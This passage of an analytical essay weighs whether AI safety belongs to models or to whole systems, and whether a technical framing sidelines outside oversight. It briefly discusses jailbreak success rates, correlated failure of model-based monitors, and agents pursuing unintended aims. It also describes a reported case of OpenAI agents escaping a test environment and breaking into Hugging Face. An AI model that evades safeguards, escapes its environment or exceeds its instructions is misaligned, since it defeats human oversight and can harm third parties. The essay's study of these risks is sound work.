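Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reached a similar conclusion for different reasons in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology in March 2024. They argue that a model often lacks the information it would need to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and that someone who wants to misuse it can easily withhold that information.

Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks the recipient into opening something harmful. Suppose a criminal asks a model for a message telling an accountant that a project is due tonight and that she should open the attached form. A colleague might want the same message. The danger is in the attachment, which the criminal has no reason to show the model. A model calculates its answer from its input, so if the criminal and the colleague type the same words, training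 can't make it treat them differently. The developer can have it help both or refuse both, but refusing would lose customers who write marketing emails for a living.

Narayanan and Kapoor find the same pattern elsewhere. Most of the questions a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask are about synthetic biology in general. A propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context himself, so he doesn't need a model that lies. They cite research that found true but misleading content on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false content did.

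Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on what information the model receives. It would weaken if the model could inspect the attachment, or had a record showing that the same customer had requested 400 similar emails that morning. They make a related point when they write that detecting misuse afterwards is much easier than preventing it in the model, because an analyst can look at everything an account has done. Leveson's argument would not weaken in the same way, because more information would not give her valve any safety of its own.

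The essay is mainly about misuse, and they think its argument applies less strongly to accidents and reward hacking. Even within misuse, they make exceptions for material that is objectionable however it is used, such as AI-generated sexual images of children, and for copyrighted text that a model has memorised. They made a third exception for intimate images of people who had not consented, but withdrew it after a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether someone has consented. They add that a developer may still reasonably block all nude images, because refusing to generate them inconveniences users much less than refusing to write emails.

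Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if the model can't prevent most misuse, the main defences should be where the harm would occur. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, for example, stop phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. Testers already know that someone could misuse the model, so they should instead use red-teaming to try to find out what attackers will soon be able to do with it, in time for others to prepare.

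Narayanan and Kapoor want third parties to lead this work because developers have little incentive to look for dangers they can't fix by changing the model. A developer that finds its model giving out dangerous information can retrain the model and avoid bad publicity, so it has some incentive to look. But if it builds the most powerful hacking tool it can from its own model, it may discover a danger it can't remove. It would then have to admit that it was knowingly releasing a product that people could use for attacks, so they say it is better off not finding out. Outsiders don't have this problem, though they may have others. The essay notes that until recently a small number of effective altruism organisations had funded the groups that produced much of the evidence on biological risks from language models.

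This supports outside *testing*, which is still largely technical. The essay, by two prominent critics of the technical framing, is much less definite about liability. It says developers should bear some of the costs of misuse but sees no legal tool for making them do so, and calls this the great challenge of AI policy. It thus treats liability as a policy question, as many technical researchers would.

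### Measures that do work on the model

Cullen O'Keefe, who writes about AI and law, replied in May 2024 with "AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property" in *Jural Networks*. He argues that people can sometimes make AI safer by changing the model directly, and sometimes by changing the system or setting in which it is deployed. Deciding which is best takes skill, and he thinks blanket statements in favour of either are unhelpful.

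The disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that red-teaming and aligning models were not useless, and they conceded some exceptions to their claim. O'Keefe also uses "model property" to discuss where it makes sense to intervene, whereas they mostly use it to discuss where anyone can find out whether AI is safe. Replacing a valve can make a plant safer even though nobody could have judged the plant's safety from the valve alone. Leveson's argument is therefore compatible with O'Keefe's.

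Open-weight models probably support O'Keefe's argument best. Once people have downloaded a model, they can run it without the developer's filters and monitors, so many of the developer's opportunities to prevent misuse come before release. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) proposes removing dangerous text from the training data, so that the safeguard is harder to undo than one added after training. This avoids part of the missing-context problem, because a model that never learned how to make a pathogen doesn't need to identify who is asking. But the text is dual-use, meaning that honest biologists may want it too.

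No model-level method seems to be enough, even according to people who develop such methods. *Position* (2026), a paper on limiting what models can do, finds that data filters, changes to the model and guardrails each have characteristic weaknesses, and recommends combining the three. Even the guardrails are software, so a developer could follow this advice completely without any outside inspection.

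In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), of the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, try to connect the two traditions. Downstream safety is their name for traditional safety engineering, which assesses a product where people will use it. A humanoid robot, for example, needs different protections in a care home, where it might press too hard on a frail resident, than in a factory, where maintenance workers need to be able to switch off its autonomy before they approach. Engineers start with a hazard, such as a syringe pump delivering the wrong dose, and trace it back to possible causes, such as a sticking valve.

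In upstream safety, developers of general-purpose models ask whether a model has dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and then test and retrain it, largely without reference to any particular use. Car makers have a similar idea, the "safety element out of context", a component that engineers analyse before they know where it will go. McDermid and colleagues have found this analysis hard even for an electric motor, because engineers need to consider every possible arrangement, such as one motor for each wheel or only one on the rear axle.

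Results from tests without a context are also hard to interpret. McDermid and colleagues point out that traditional safety engineers might accept one dangerous failure in a million operations, while attempts to get round a language model's safeguards had success rates in the tens of per cent. Whether that is alarming depends on what other safeguards stand between the model and the harm. Three independent safeguards that each miss one attack in a hundred would together miss one in a million. But if all three rely on models trained on the same data, they may miss the same attacks, and together they could still miss close to one in a hundred. Safety engineers call this a common mode failure, and testing any one safeguard alone would not reveal it.

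McDermid and colleagues want upstream research to give downstream engineers a list of ways models go wrong. Their example is distributional shift, one of the problems Amodei and colleagues described with their cleaning robot. An engineer working on a self-driving car would turn this general problem into specific questions, such as whether French and German road signs differ in ways that could cause a crash. Model research is useful to system safety as long as someone does this work.

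These engineers also describe a role for outsiders that is common in aviation and medicine. The developer does most of the safety analysis because it can see the design, and more independent reviewers check that analysis as the potential for harm grows. The developer sets out its reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product is acceptably safe for a specific use in a defined setting. The safety case often goes to a regulator for approval. External oversight is therefore part of how these engineers do safety.

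### Agents that act on their own

An obvious weakness of the valve comparison is that a valve stays where engineers put it and isn't trying to do anything. Suppose training has left an AI agent with an aim its developer never intended, such as getting access to more computers, and the agent pursues this aim whether it is working for a hospital or a bank. Investigators would find the same hazard in both places, and the natural explanation would be the model.

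Leveson could correctly answer that even this agent is harmless on a computer with no connection to anything. But it is still useful to call the agent dangerous, just as it is useful to call petrol flammable even though it doesn't burn without oxygen. If a model is dangerous in nearly every setting where anyone would want to use it, fixing the model once may do more good than adding protections in thousands of places. Although the system-safety argument rules out certifying a model as safe everywhere, researchers can still find that a model is dangerous almost everywhere, and much alignment research tries to find or prevent that.

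Agents can also change the setting they are in. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had left the test environment where the company meant to study them. Such escapes make it harder to assess a system by first setting its boundary and then examining what is inside. The escape also depended on factors outside the model, including how well the company had built the environment and, if California's attorney general is right, how highly its managers valued safety. Either a model with better aims or a better test environment might have been enough to prevent it.

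The 2024 argument about missing context therefore applies only partly to these agents. It assumes that a person wants to do harm and hides this from the model. When an agent goes beyond its instructions unasked, there may be nobody hiding anything. If the instructions stated the limits clearly, the agent had the information it needed, and why training didn't make it stay within them is a question about the model. Missing information could still matter in some cases. For example, an agent in a security exercise might attack a stranger's server because nothing it has received distinguishes that server from the practice targets.

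The argument has probably also lost some force for deliberate misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor said red-teaming should provide early warning of developments such as an AI system that could gather details from social media, write the phishing email, take over the account, steal the data and hide the evidence. An agent that did all this would have far more context than a chatbot that only wrote the email, so a developer could reasonably train it to refuse. The attacker could still divide the work among several accounts, so that the agent on each one saw only one innocent-looking step, but hiding the attack this way would take more effort.

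The essay's recommendations depend less on the details. Targets need good security of their own whether the attacker is a criminal with a chatbot or an agent nobody instructed. Developers still have a reason not to look too hard for dangers they can't remove.

As models become more capable, developers would also have to prove different things. McDermid and colleagues discuss a proposal for safety cases that uses four kinds of argument. The developer of a weak model can argue inability, meaning that the model could not cause an unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting. This comes closest to proving safety from the model alone, although McDermid and colleagues doubt how strong the argument can be when nobody fully understands the model. Once a model is too capable for that argument, the developer can argue that existing controls would prevent disaster, which requires evidence about the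 wider system. The developer can also argue trustworthiness, meaning that the model could cause a catastrophe but robustly behaves as intended, which again depends on the model itself. The fourth argument is deference, in which the developer relies on another AI system's judgment that the model is safe. McDermid and colleagues consider this highly questionable, partly because the second system may share the model's faults.

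### "Safe AI" and "safe use of AI"

*AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025) argues that engineers respond to more capable AI in the wrong way. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who wrote it, specialise in assurance, which means justifying confidence in critical systems. They arrange AI systems by how much of the work AI does. In a self-driving car, conventional engineering surrounds the AI, and engineers can treat the AI as an untrusted black box and check its outputs separately. In a system built for a purpose such as logistics, they can still identify the specific harms and decide how dependable each part needs to be. Some products are little more than a wrapper around a language model. General-purpose agents, at the far end, can do almost any task people do at a computer, and it is hard even to say what a correct result would be.

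Bloomfield and Rushby recommend making the whole system safe with monitors, partitions between its parts, and designs that fail safely. They write that as AI takes over more of the system, engineers tend to do the opposite and move from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI". The engineers stop building checks around the model and try to make the model itself trustworthy. Bloomfield and Rushby regard aligning an opaque model as an intractable problem. Training suppresses harmful outputs imperfectly, because there are huge numbers of defects that are each very rare.

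They are not entirely consistent about work on the model itself. They call internal tuning "welcome and necessary" but insufficient, then conclude that engineers should stop trying to align AI models. The first, more moderate claim is easier to defend, especially since they also observe that when AI does most of the work, checking it usually takes more AI, and the checker has to be demonstrably more reliable than what it checks. Somebody has to make that checking model reliable, so using AI safely in such cases depends on some success in making safe AI. In October 2025 they also thought human-level AI was far off, and many AI safety researchers would disagree. Their case for checks does not depend on this, since a more capable model would presumably need them more.

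Bloomfield and Rushby ask for *external* checking, by which they mean external to the model. OpenAI's own staff could build every monitor and partition they list. They do urge governments to require such designs and to regulate deployed systems instead of models, which would involve outsiders. But most of their advice to engineers concerns software architecture. Someone could agree that safety belongs to the system, follow that advice, and still hold the technical framing, because that framing covers a model *or its software*.

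### What else the critics need to show

The fact that safety belongs to whole systems doesn't show that AI safety excludes external oversight. Health belongs to the whole person, but cardiology isn't misguided for studying hearts, and medicine still includes the study of diet. To show that AI safety does exclude external oversight, critics need several further premises, most of them factual claims about people and money.

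Showing that the field leaves outside oversight out of its scope requires evidence that its working definition of safety is confined to models and software. Narayanan and Kapoor say the assumption that safety is a property of models is so widespread in the AI community that it is rarely stated. As evidence, they point to companies' spending on red-teaming, researchers' efforts to repair alignment methods, and policymakers' search for a threshold of training computation. But people could do all of these things while thinking that models are only one part of the problem. Windows on Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) mentions a broad sense of AI safety, making sure that nothing bad happens as a result of training or deploying a model, and then says that it will focus on technical means of preventing large-scale harm. Choosing that focus is not the same as denying that safety includes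 other work.

The critics' argument also depends on the relevant system including outside institutions, as it does for Leveson. In a passage that Dobbe quotes, she includes the licensing of critical employees and the legal system's effect on accident investigations among the concerns of system safety. In *Engineering a Safer World* she calls for more effective regulation but warns that lawsuits can stifle innovation and that searching for someone to blame makes people less open with investigators. Researchers who adopted her principles might therefore welcome work on incident reporting but be less enthusiastic about work on liability.

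To show that oversight is underfunded, or that model work is misdirected, critics need evidence that the next million dollars would prevent more harm if spent on inspectors or auditors than on interpretability. Leveson reports that many of the most effective safety improvements in aviation came in the social and organisational parts of the system. This is suggestive, but aviation engineers understand aircraft far better than anyone understands a large language model, so the remaining gains in aviation may come from organisational changes for reasons that don't yet apply to AI.

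The premise that most weakens the division-of-labour defence is that technical and institutional work can't safely be done separately. Dobbe complains that the drafters of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI put technical and non-technical measures into separate working groups. If hazards come from interactions between parts of a system, a group of ML researchers and a group of lawyers could each do excellent work and miss the same danger, as the people responsible for the lander's legs and software did.

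The lander shows that somebody has to be responsible for how the pieces fit together, not that engineers should stop specialising. McDermid and colleagues sketch a safety case made of separate modules, with arguments about the general-purpose model, any version trained for a specific purpose, the system around it, and the ethics of using it at all. Different experts could write each module, as long as someone checked that the claims in one supported the assumptions in the next. For an aircraft, the manufacturer does this checking and a regulator oversees it. It is less clear who should do it when thousands of companies build products on the same language model. Britain's maritime regulator would be responsible for an AI system that planned ships' voyages, but it would presumably have to rely on the model's developer for most of what it knew about the model.

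## How a technical definition could narrow research

Because a narrow definition of AI safety doesn't forbid research on outside oversight, it could reduce that research only indirectly, by affecting which questions researchers choose, what reviewers accept, what students learn and whom governments ask for advice. Critics of the technical framing have described each of these effects, but the evidence for them is uneven.

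### From a definition to a narrower field

The narrowing would start when researchers turn a worry into a question they can work on. After the July 2026 hack, for example, someone might ask how the public could reliably find out that a company had lost control of its agents. Training or testing a model wouldn't answer that, so an ML researcher could instead ask how often monitoring software detects an agent leaving its test environment. That is a good question with a numerical answer, but it is a different one, because a company with perfect monitoring could still keep quiet about what it found.

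*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), by Andrew Selbst and four co-authors, describes this kind of substitution. Computer scientists make problems manageable through abstraction, which means treating part of the world as a box with inputs and outputs and ignoring the rest. The paper lists five ways this can go wrong, called traps. In the framing trap, researchers draw the box too small. For example, they might make a program equally accurate at predicting which black and white defendants will reoffend but leave out the judge, who may follow the predictions for some defendants and ignore them for others. In the formalism trap, they replace a contested idea such as fairness with a formula that captures only part of it. In the solutionism trap, they never consider that the best remedy might involve no technology. The remaining traps are moving a tool to a setting it was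 not designed for and overlooking how people change their behaviour once the tool arrives.

Selbst and his co-authors were writing about fairness, but *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) applies their idea to AI safety and neighbouring fields. According to the paper, AI safety changed the goal of AI development from merely optimal systems to "provably beneficial" ones. Proving that a system is beneficial requires a formal definition of benefit, which creates a risk of falling into the formalism trap.

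Abstraction can be useful. Amodei and colleagues learned something about side effects by imagining a robot and a vase, and they would have learned less by starting with the whole office. Abstraction becomes a problem if researchers forget what they left out, or if nobody else is studying it.

Reviewers could then reinforce the choice. According to the same paper, AI safety had no conference of its own in 2021, and its researchers often met at workshops within large AI and machine-learning conferences. A reviewer there knows how to check an experiment but may not be able to judge an argument about reporting thresholds. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) suggests that narrow technical solutions persist partly because they are easier to score. AUC, short for "area under the curve", is a common measure of how well a model separates one kind of case from another, such as harmful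 outputs from useful ones, and no equally convenient number measures how well a regulator does its job.

Students would learn from this what kind of work gets them accepted. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) found some direct evidence of such pressure. They surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and AI ethics, recruited mainly through a 2026 conference. They also interviewed 17 of them about research with human subjects, such as experiments on users or interviews with people affected by AI. Several interviewees had advisers or institutions that discouraged such work or saw little value in it. One doctoral student planned to "shoehorn in the things that I think are important" while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research.

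The survey results are more mixed. Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less than any other group. Sociotechnical researchers rated human methods 0.74 points more useful than alternatives such as automated benchmarks. The gap was 0.32 points smaller among technical researchers, so they also rated human methods more useful, at least for serious and current risks.

Bo and colleagues also asked what had held people back, on a scale from 0 to 4. Lack of time averaged 2.6 and lack of funding 2.3, while effects on publications and careers averaged only about 1. One interviewee had given up a study that would have cost about $300,000 after losing a grant, and another put the cost of a computational paper at less than $1,000. If these answers are typical, time and money matter more than reviewers' tastes. But research with human subjects is only a rough stand-in for research on external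 oversight. A lawyer who studies the text of SB 53 needs neither volunteers nor an expensive laboratory, so she may face different obstacles.

Finally, people outside ML could lose standing as experts on safety. If a government looks for AI safety experts and finds mostly ML researchers, it will hear mostly about models. It may then fund more research on models, which gives the next group of students a reason to train in ML. After a few rounds of this, the narrow definition would look like a plain description of AI safety work.

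### Boundaries and jurisdiction

In 1983, the sociologist Thomas Gieryn studied disputes like this and gave the name "boundary work" to scientists' efforts to describe science in ways that set it apart from its rivals and support its claims to authority, money or independence. One of his examples is John Tyndall, a Victorian physicist who stressed how practical science was when he compared it with religion, and how pure it was when he compared it with engineering. Both descriptions were true. Boundary work emphasises the differences between groups, unlike the boundary object that Wang describes, which helps groups cooperate despite them.

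Andrew Abbott, another sociologist, studied how professions compete for jurisdiction over a problem, meaning the accepted right to say what is wrong and what to do about it. In the United States around 1900, for example, clergymen, neurologists and psychiatrists all claimed jurisdiction over personal troubles. Abbott observed that such a contest can end with one profession winning outright, working under another's direction, or dividing the work with its rival. A division of labour between professions therefore doesn't show that they never competed for jurisdiction.

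Kroll and colleagues say their argument is about jurisdiction. They object that researchers, developers and journalists turn to a small and unrepresentative group of technical experts for answers to the social problems those experts' inventions cause. They compare these experts to Henry Ford, who built cars, and Robert Moses, who built New York's highways, because both men used their technical authority to claim control over the social consequences. They think such claims strengthen the technology industry's hold on public institutions. Like Leveson, they trace harm to interactions across a whole system, and conclude that technical expertise can't replace expertise in those interactions. They ask what use a voluntary test is if a company's leaders routinely release products that fail it.

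That last question is a good one, and improving the test would not answer it. But Kroll and colleagues rely mainly on disasters in other industries, which can show that organisations matter to safety but not that AI researchers have pushed anyone out. They also narrow the field themselves by rejecting questions about risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself or from hypothetical future inventions, which would exclude much alignment research. And they warn that ignoring experts in system safety is likely to lead to disaster. Those experts stand to gain from this claim as much as ML researchers gain from the opposite one. Either claim could still be true, but deciding between them requires evidence about whose work reduces harm.

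### The definition people profess and the one they apply

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that AI safety should be defined by its aim of reducing harm from AI. This definition doesn't give any profession authority over the field. They expect many AI safety researchers to agree with it when asked, but complain that researchers often speak and act as though a narrower definition were true.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that many researchers in practice restrict AI safety to catastrophes caused by future systems, and treat bias, misinformation and privacy as marginal. Their evidence is mostly quotations. The AI Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss technical work, says it exists mainly because powerful misaligned AI may be the greatest risk civilisation has ever faced. Wikipedia's article on AI safety first defines the field broadly, but adds that it is particularly concerned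 with existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. Richard Ngo, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, begins an introduction to the subject by discussing AI systems far more intelligent than people.

This is reasonable evidence about which *harms* the field emphasises, but external oversight depends more on which *methods* it accepts. Someone who worries only about extinction may still strongly support outside inspectors. As evidence that the field restricts its methods, Harding and Kirk-Giannini point to the idea that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering. But the main passage they quote comes from a 2023 paper in which Laura Weidinger and colleagues argued for broadening the field through a sociotechnical approach that would unite research on ethics and safety. Quotations also show how people describe their field more than how they apply the concept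 of AI safety in practice. The decisions of reviewers and funders would be better evidence of how they apply it.

Their objection to the engineering definition is more convincing. They argue that the definition has content only if safety engineering has distinctive methods and research counts as AI safety only to the extent that it uses them. Besides licensing proposals, that would exclude philosophical work on whether intelligent agents would generally have reasons to seek power, and attempts to estimate the risk of catastrophe. Developers could then claim to be committed to safety while ignoring important research that isn't engineering.

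The objection also bears on critics who draw on system safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini list Dobbe among the writers who connect AI safety with safety engineering, though they note that some of these writers only want to borrow its lessons, which excludes no work from AI safety. But a critic who replaced "AI safety is machine learning" with "AI safety is system safety" would still be defining the field by its methods, and a philosopher's argument about power-seeking could fail both tests. The new definition would still include far more external oversight, since Leveson counts regulators and licensing among the concerns of system safety. The engineering definition that Harding and Kirk-Giannini attack doesn't match hers very well because it is largely technical.

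To show that their own definition is best, Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three imaginary research communities. The first ranks projects by how much harm they can be expected to prevent. The second considers only catastrophes from future systems, and the third considers only projects that use engineering methods. They argue that the first community would prevent the most harm, because each restriction would sometimes rule out a better project.

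This is true almost by definition, but it depends on the community being able to tell which projects are better. Suppose a panel of ML researchers has to choose between a new training method and a study of liability. They can judge the training method fairly well but may only be guessing about the liability study. If their guesses are bad enough, they could prevent more harm by considering only projects they understand, provided that somebody else funds the liability study. A panel with both kinds of expertise would probably do better still, and this is closer to what Harding and Kirk-Giannini want. They recommend that research on social and catastrophic harms appear in the same venues, and that companies stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

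### What studies of the community found

In *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe the people in the field as an epistemic community, a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They trace this community largely to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, and to longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future. An announcement from Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre where several of them worked, lists four core sites of the community's culture: career advice and web forums, forecasts of AI's progress, research papers, and prize competitions.

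Newcomers could learn the field's boundaries from career advice, forums, forecasts and prizes. Career advisers recommend some jobs over others, and forum members show which ideas they take seriously. Forecasts can make some dangers seem more urgent, and prizes reward answers to questions that somebody in the community has already chosen. Ahmed and colleagues, quoted by Kroll and colleagues, conclude that the community has "converged around a narrow set of technical solutions" that don't engage with work outside its ideological and disciplinary boundaries.

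The study is qualitative, so it can show how these practices fit together but not how many researchers they influence or what those researchers would otherwise have studied. It also concentrates on one community without comparing it to others. Other fields have forums, prizes and career advisers too, so it is hard to say whether AI safety is unusually closed. Ahmed and colleagues also describe boundaries that are ideological as well as disciplinary, and the technical framing doesn't exclude a lawyer who stays away because she dislikes effective altruism.

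*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) answers their criticism by proposing a code for researchers. It accepts that a close-knit community may become a monoculture, and notes that this one relies heavily on trust and reputation and has outsized influence on policy. Under the code, researchers would have to share their materials, document their work explicitly and disclose red-teaming results, so that outsiders could check and challenge their claims. This would probably improve the research the field already does, but it wouldn't make anyone more likely to count a study of incident reporting as safety research.

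Interviews with experts give a different impression of how narrow the field is. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. He asked them to imagine that the field had prevented an existential catastrophe and explain how. Eight emphasised technical solutions, seven emphasised regulation, and six talked about spreading a safety mindset and safety tools among AI developers. Two others said they were unenthusiastic about regulation. Among the experts who favoured regulation, the most common proposal was a law requiring new models to pass safety tests before release. Five of the eight who emphasised technical solutions had such tests in mind, and McLean says these tests could help enforce regulation.

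When McLean asked AI safety experts which research or other activity would reduce existential risk most, six named mechanistic interpretability, an especially detailed kind of interpretability research. Four named tests of models' outward behaviour, and four named governance research or technical work that supports it. One of this last group wanted to know how an international watchdog could detect that someone was training a large model, a partly technical project that only makes sense if there is a watchdog. These answers are hard to reconcile with the claim that AI safety experts have no interest in institutions.

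McLean acknowledges that these numbers have limits. He chose participants partly for their diversity of opinion and partly because he could easily reach them, and all of them took existential risk at least somewhat seriously. Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the field's oldest organisations, took part. The seven people he counts as favouring regulation are those who thought it worth mentioning, and others may have favoured it too, so a count of eight does not show more support than a count of seven.

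When asked about the field's mistakes, three interviewees said it had underestimated public outreach and policy. McLean writes that there is now a lot of work on AI governance, but that most people in AI safety long considered it a dead end. One interviewee, Jamie Bernardi, attributed this to distrust of governments and little faith in people's ability to coordinate. Another, Holly Elmore, who founded the American branch of the campaign group PauseAI, suspected that people unconsciously wanted the solution to be technical because they would like to save the world by doing work they enjoy. Neither explanation depends on how anyone defined safety. If Elmore is right, a broader definition might change very little, because people would still choose the technical work they enjoy.

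Eight of McLean's interviewees called the field too insular, and others have since made the same complaint. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a field that trains and funds its own researchers, who often publish on their own websites. The AI Alignment Forum's moderators tell would-be members that working on alignment professionally is not enough to get in. The article also gives the researchers' main defence, which is that formal publishing is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he likens to three years in other fields. Transformer's main funder is also one of the largest funders of AI safety, so the criticism comes from a publication with financial ties to the field.

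But the outsiders in this dispute are mostly academic computer scientists. Some of them complain that newcomers to interpretability reinvent existing methods. Only two of McLean's eight said that the field's computer scientists and mathematicians undervalue other disciplines, while others complained about jargon or too little contact with universities. AI safety could bring in many more academic computer scientists without including any lawyers.

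In 2026, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* blamed a technical community for sounding the alarm before it had built a broad political coalition. Bo and colleagues recruited most of their participants through a conference meant to bring disciplines together, but one interviewee said its attempts "didn't quite work this year". Another thought the conference still reflected AI safety more than AI ethics, because the safety groups had more money and presence. These are only two people's impressions, but they suggest that inviting other disciplines to the same event may not be enough.

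### The case for a division of labour

Defenders of the current division of labor can point to differences in skill. An ML researcher who spent a year on liability law would probably produce mediocre legal scholarship, and would give up a year of technical work that few lawyers could do. If both jobs matter, it makes sense for each person to do the one they are better at. This also explains why technical researchers write little about regulators, without assuming that anyone looks down on the subject.

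Researchers also need problems they can make progress on. "How can society keep AI companies honest?" is an important question, but a doctoral student could spend years on it without knowing whether she was any closer to an answer. Leike and colleagues' gridworlds were far less realistic, but anyone who ran them could tell whether an algorithm had done what the researchers wanted. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves point out that technical work on existing systems is much easier to do and to assess. The simplification that Selbst and his co-authors call a trap is often useful when it goes well.

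The defence is probably strongest on standards. Researchers can maintain standards only for work they know how to judge, which would be difficult in a field that covered everything from neural networks to tort law. It is already hard. In Bo and colleagues' interviews, a governance researcher called existing trials of how people interact with AI badly designed and poorly controlled, while a technical researcher thought qualitative evidence might be easier to manipulate than numbers. If reviewers like these had to judge each other's papers, they might reject good ones and accept bad ones. Bo and colleagues, who want more research with human subjects, also warn against "human-washing", in which researchers include people superficially to make a study look valid. Something similar could happen to external oversight if ML researchers added a page about regulators to every paper.

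Harding and Kirk-Giannini anticipate the related objection that their definition is so broad that it is trivial. They reply that it excludes plenty of work, such as research on whether the people who control AI hold their power legitimately. Even so, one group of reviewers might still be unable to judge everything the definition covers. A broad field might solve this with separate journals and panels for law, engineering and philosophy, as medicine does for its specialities. Work within AI safety would then be divided among specialists, and the remaining dispute would be about the name.

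Work outside AI safety can still be strong. AI governance has its own agendas and careers, and its researchers can submit a paper on SB 53 to a law review whose editors understand statutes. In Bo and colleagues' survey, 25 of the 93 participants gave governance as their main area, compared with 32 for technical research. These counts are weak evidence of the fields' relative size, because Bo and colleagues deliberately recruited across disciplines. But 77 of the 93 identified with more than one area, so the boundary can't be very hard to cross, at least for people who attend such a conference.

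Keeping oversight research separate from AI safety may even protect it. Three of McLean's interviewees thought the AI safety community was too cosy with the leading AI companies, where many safety researchers work. A legal scholar with no prospect of a job at OpenAI may find it easier to recommend inspections that OpenAI would dislike. If oversight research became a branch of AI safety, it might gain money and prestige but lose some of its independence from the companies.

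There is a good case for specialisation, but other people may not be doing the rest of the work. One governance researcher told Bo and colleagues that "the studies we need for AI policy are non-existent yet". Kroll and colleagues observe that nobody talks about "responsible civil engineering" or "trustworthy medicine". Those professions already have outside bodies and established customs that make safety practices enforceable. A structural engineer can leave inspection to the building inspectorate because one exists. People are still designing many of the equivalent institutions for AI, and they need to know what can be measured in a model and how a developer might evade the measurement. The division of labour works only if technical researchers help them with this, whether or not they call it safety work.

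### What each explanation predicts

Both explanations predict that ML researchers will write most papers at technical AI safety venues and that few of those papers will be about courts or inspectors. Both are also consistent with safety researchers rarely co-authoring papers with people in neighbouring fields. The explanations differ more clearly in what they predict will happen when someone tries to work across these fields.

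| Situation | If the definition narrows research | If researchers are dividing the labour |
|---|---|---|
| An AI safety venue rejects a strong paper on incident reporting as off topic | The author struggles to find another venue, or gives up the subject | A law or governance venue publishes it, and safety researchers read it |
| A respected ML researcher starts working on inspection | She loses invitations, grants or credit as a safety researcher | She keeps her standing, though she may need new collaborators |
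| A funder starts counting oversight as AI safety | Good researchers who had been unable to get support apply and win grants | Little changes, because good projects already had money |
| A government wants advice on how to inspect developers | It asks ML researchers and overlooks experts on inspection | It asks experts on inspection, and ML researchers advise them on models |
| A technical project depends on an unanswered legal question | The team ignores the question or replaces it with a technical one | The team consults a lawyer or relies on existing legal research |

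The existing studies offer only slight evidence on this. Bo and colleagues' survey found that technical researchers had a low rate of collaboration, which fits narrowing somewhat better than a division of labour, because specialists who depend on one another ought to talk. McLean's interviews somewhat favour a division of labour, since many of the experts wanted regulation to succeed and some wanted more research to support it. Neither study followed researchers who tried to move into oversight or proposals that funders turned down.

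The explanations could also be true at different times. In 2016 there were few rules for AI developers and hardly anyone to enforce them, so a small group of ML researchers had good reason to focus on what they could do themselves. Their students may have learned this choice as the definition of safety research, and kept to it after California and others began passing laws that need expert help. If so, the founders' stated reasons are weak evidence about the field today, and how researchers have responded to the new laws matters more.

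## What accident investigations found

Researchers can check a definition of safety against accident reports. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues classified accidents by which part of a machine-learning system's design had gone wrong. If investigators keep tracing real accidents to causes outside that taxonomy, such as a manager's decision or a missing inspection, researchers who rely only on the taxonomy will miss some ways of preventing accidents.

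A single case can't establish this. A list of engine faults can leave out drunk drivers, as long as nobody mistakes it for a list of everything that causes crashes. It also matters whether anyone could have done something about the omitted cause. Finding what caused an accident is different from finding what would have prevented it. If a bridge falls because a beam was too weak, a stronger beam or a competent inspector could have saved it.

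### Real cases for the 2016 problems

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) looked for real cases of three problems from the 2016 paper. They matched unsafe exploration to fatal crashes involving an Uber test car and a Tesla, negative side effects to the Netflix Prize, and scalable oversight to the Oncology Expert Advisor, a tool based on IBM's Watson system. They conclude that such failures are "hardly ever attributed to a technological malfunction" and that the reported causes lie instead in how people and institutions interact with the technology.

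The Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations, exposed customers' private viewing records. The harm came from how the company went about getting a better algorithm, whereas the robot in the 2016 paper knocked over a vase through its own actions. No improvement in the algorithm's behaviour would have prevented the harm to Netflix's customers. American law protects video records unusually well, so customers could sue, and Netflix cancelled a recommendation contest after the lawsuit. Raji and Dobbe think it is unclear whether Netflix would have been as willing to compromise without that legal pressure.

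This is a fair example of liability achieving something that work on the model could not. But Amodei and colleagues had named privacy as a related problem that other researchers were studying, so the case is better evidence that researchers labelled privacy as a separate problem than that nobody had noticed the danger.

The Watson case gives the critics less support. The M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million over five years on a tool meant to advise doctors on treating cancer. According to Raji and Dobbe, privacy laws kept the tool from using patients' records, so it relied on official guidelines and journal articles, and its advice was often too general to be useful. It also could not adapt to a new drug that changed the treatment of lung cancer, because the evidence for the drug included only four lung cancer patients. Raji and Dobbe present the end of the project as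 a result of these weaknesses, but they date the drug to 2018 and cite a 2017 article for the project's end, so the drug can't have been a reason.

No doctor trusted the Watson tool enough to use it on patients, so it was a failed product more than an accident. An ML researcher would also recognise most of its faults, namely unsuitable training data and an inability to learn from a few examples. Raji and Dobbe themselves suggest using machine learning where the data suit it, and they report that IBM had more success with genetic data. Someone could accept all of this without wanting more outside scrutiny of IBM.

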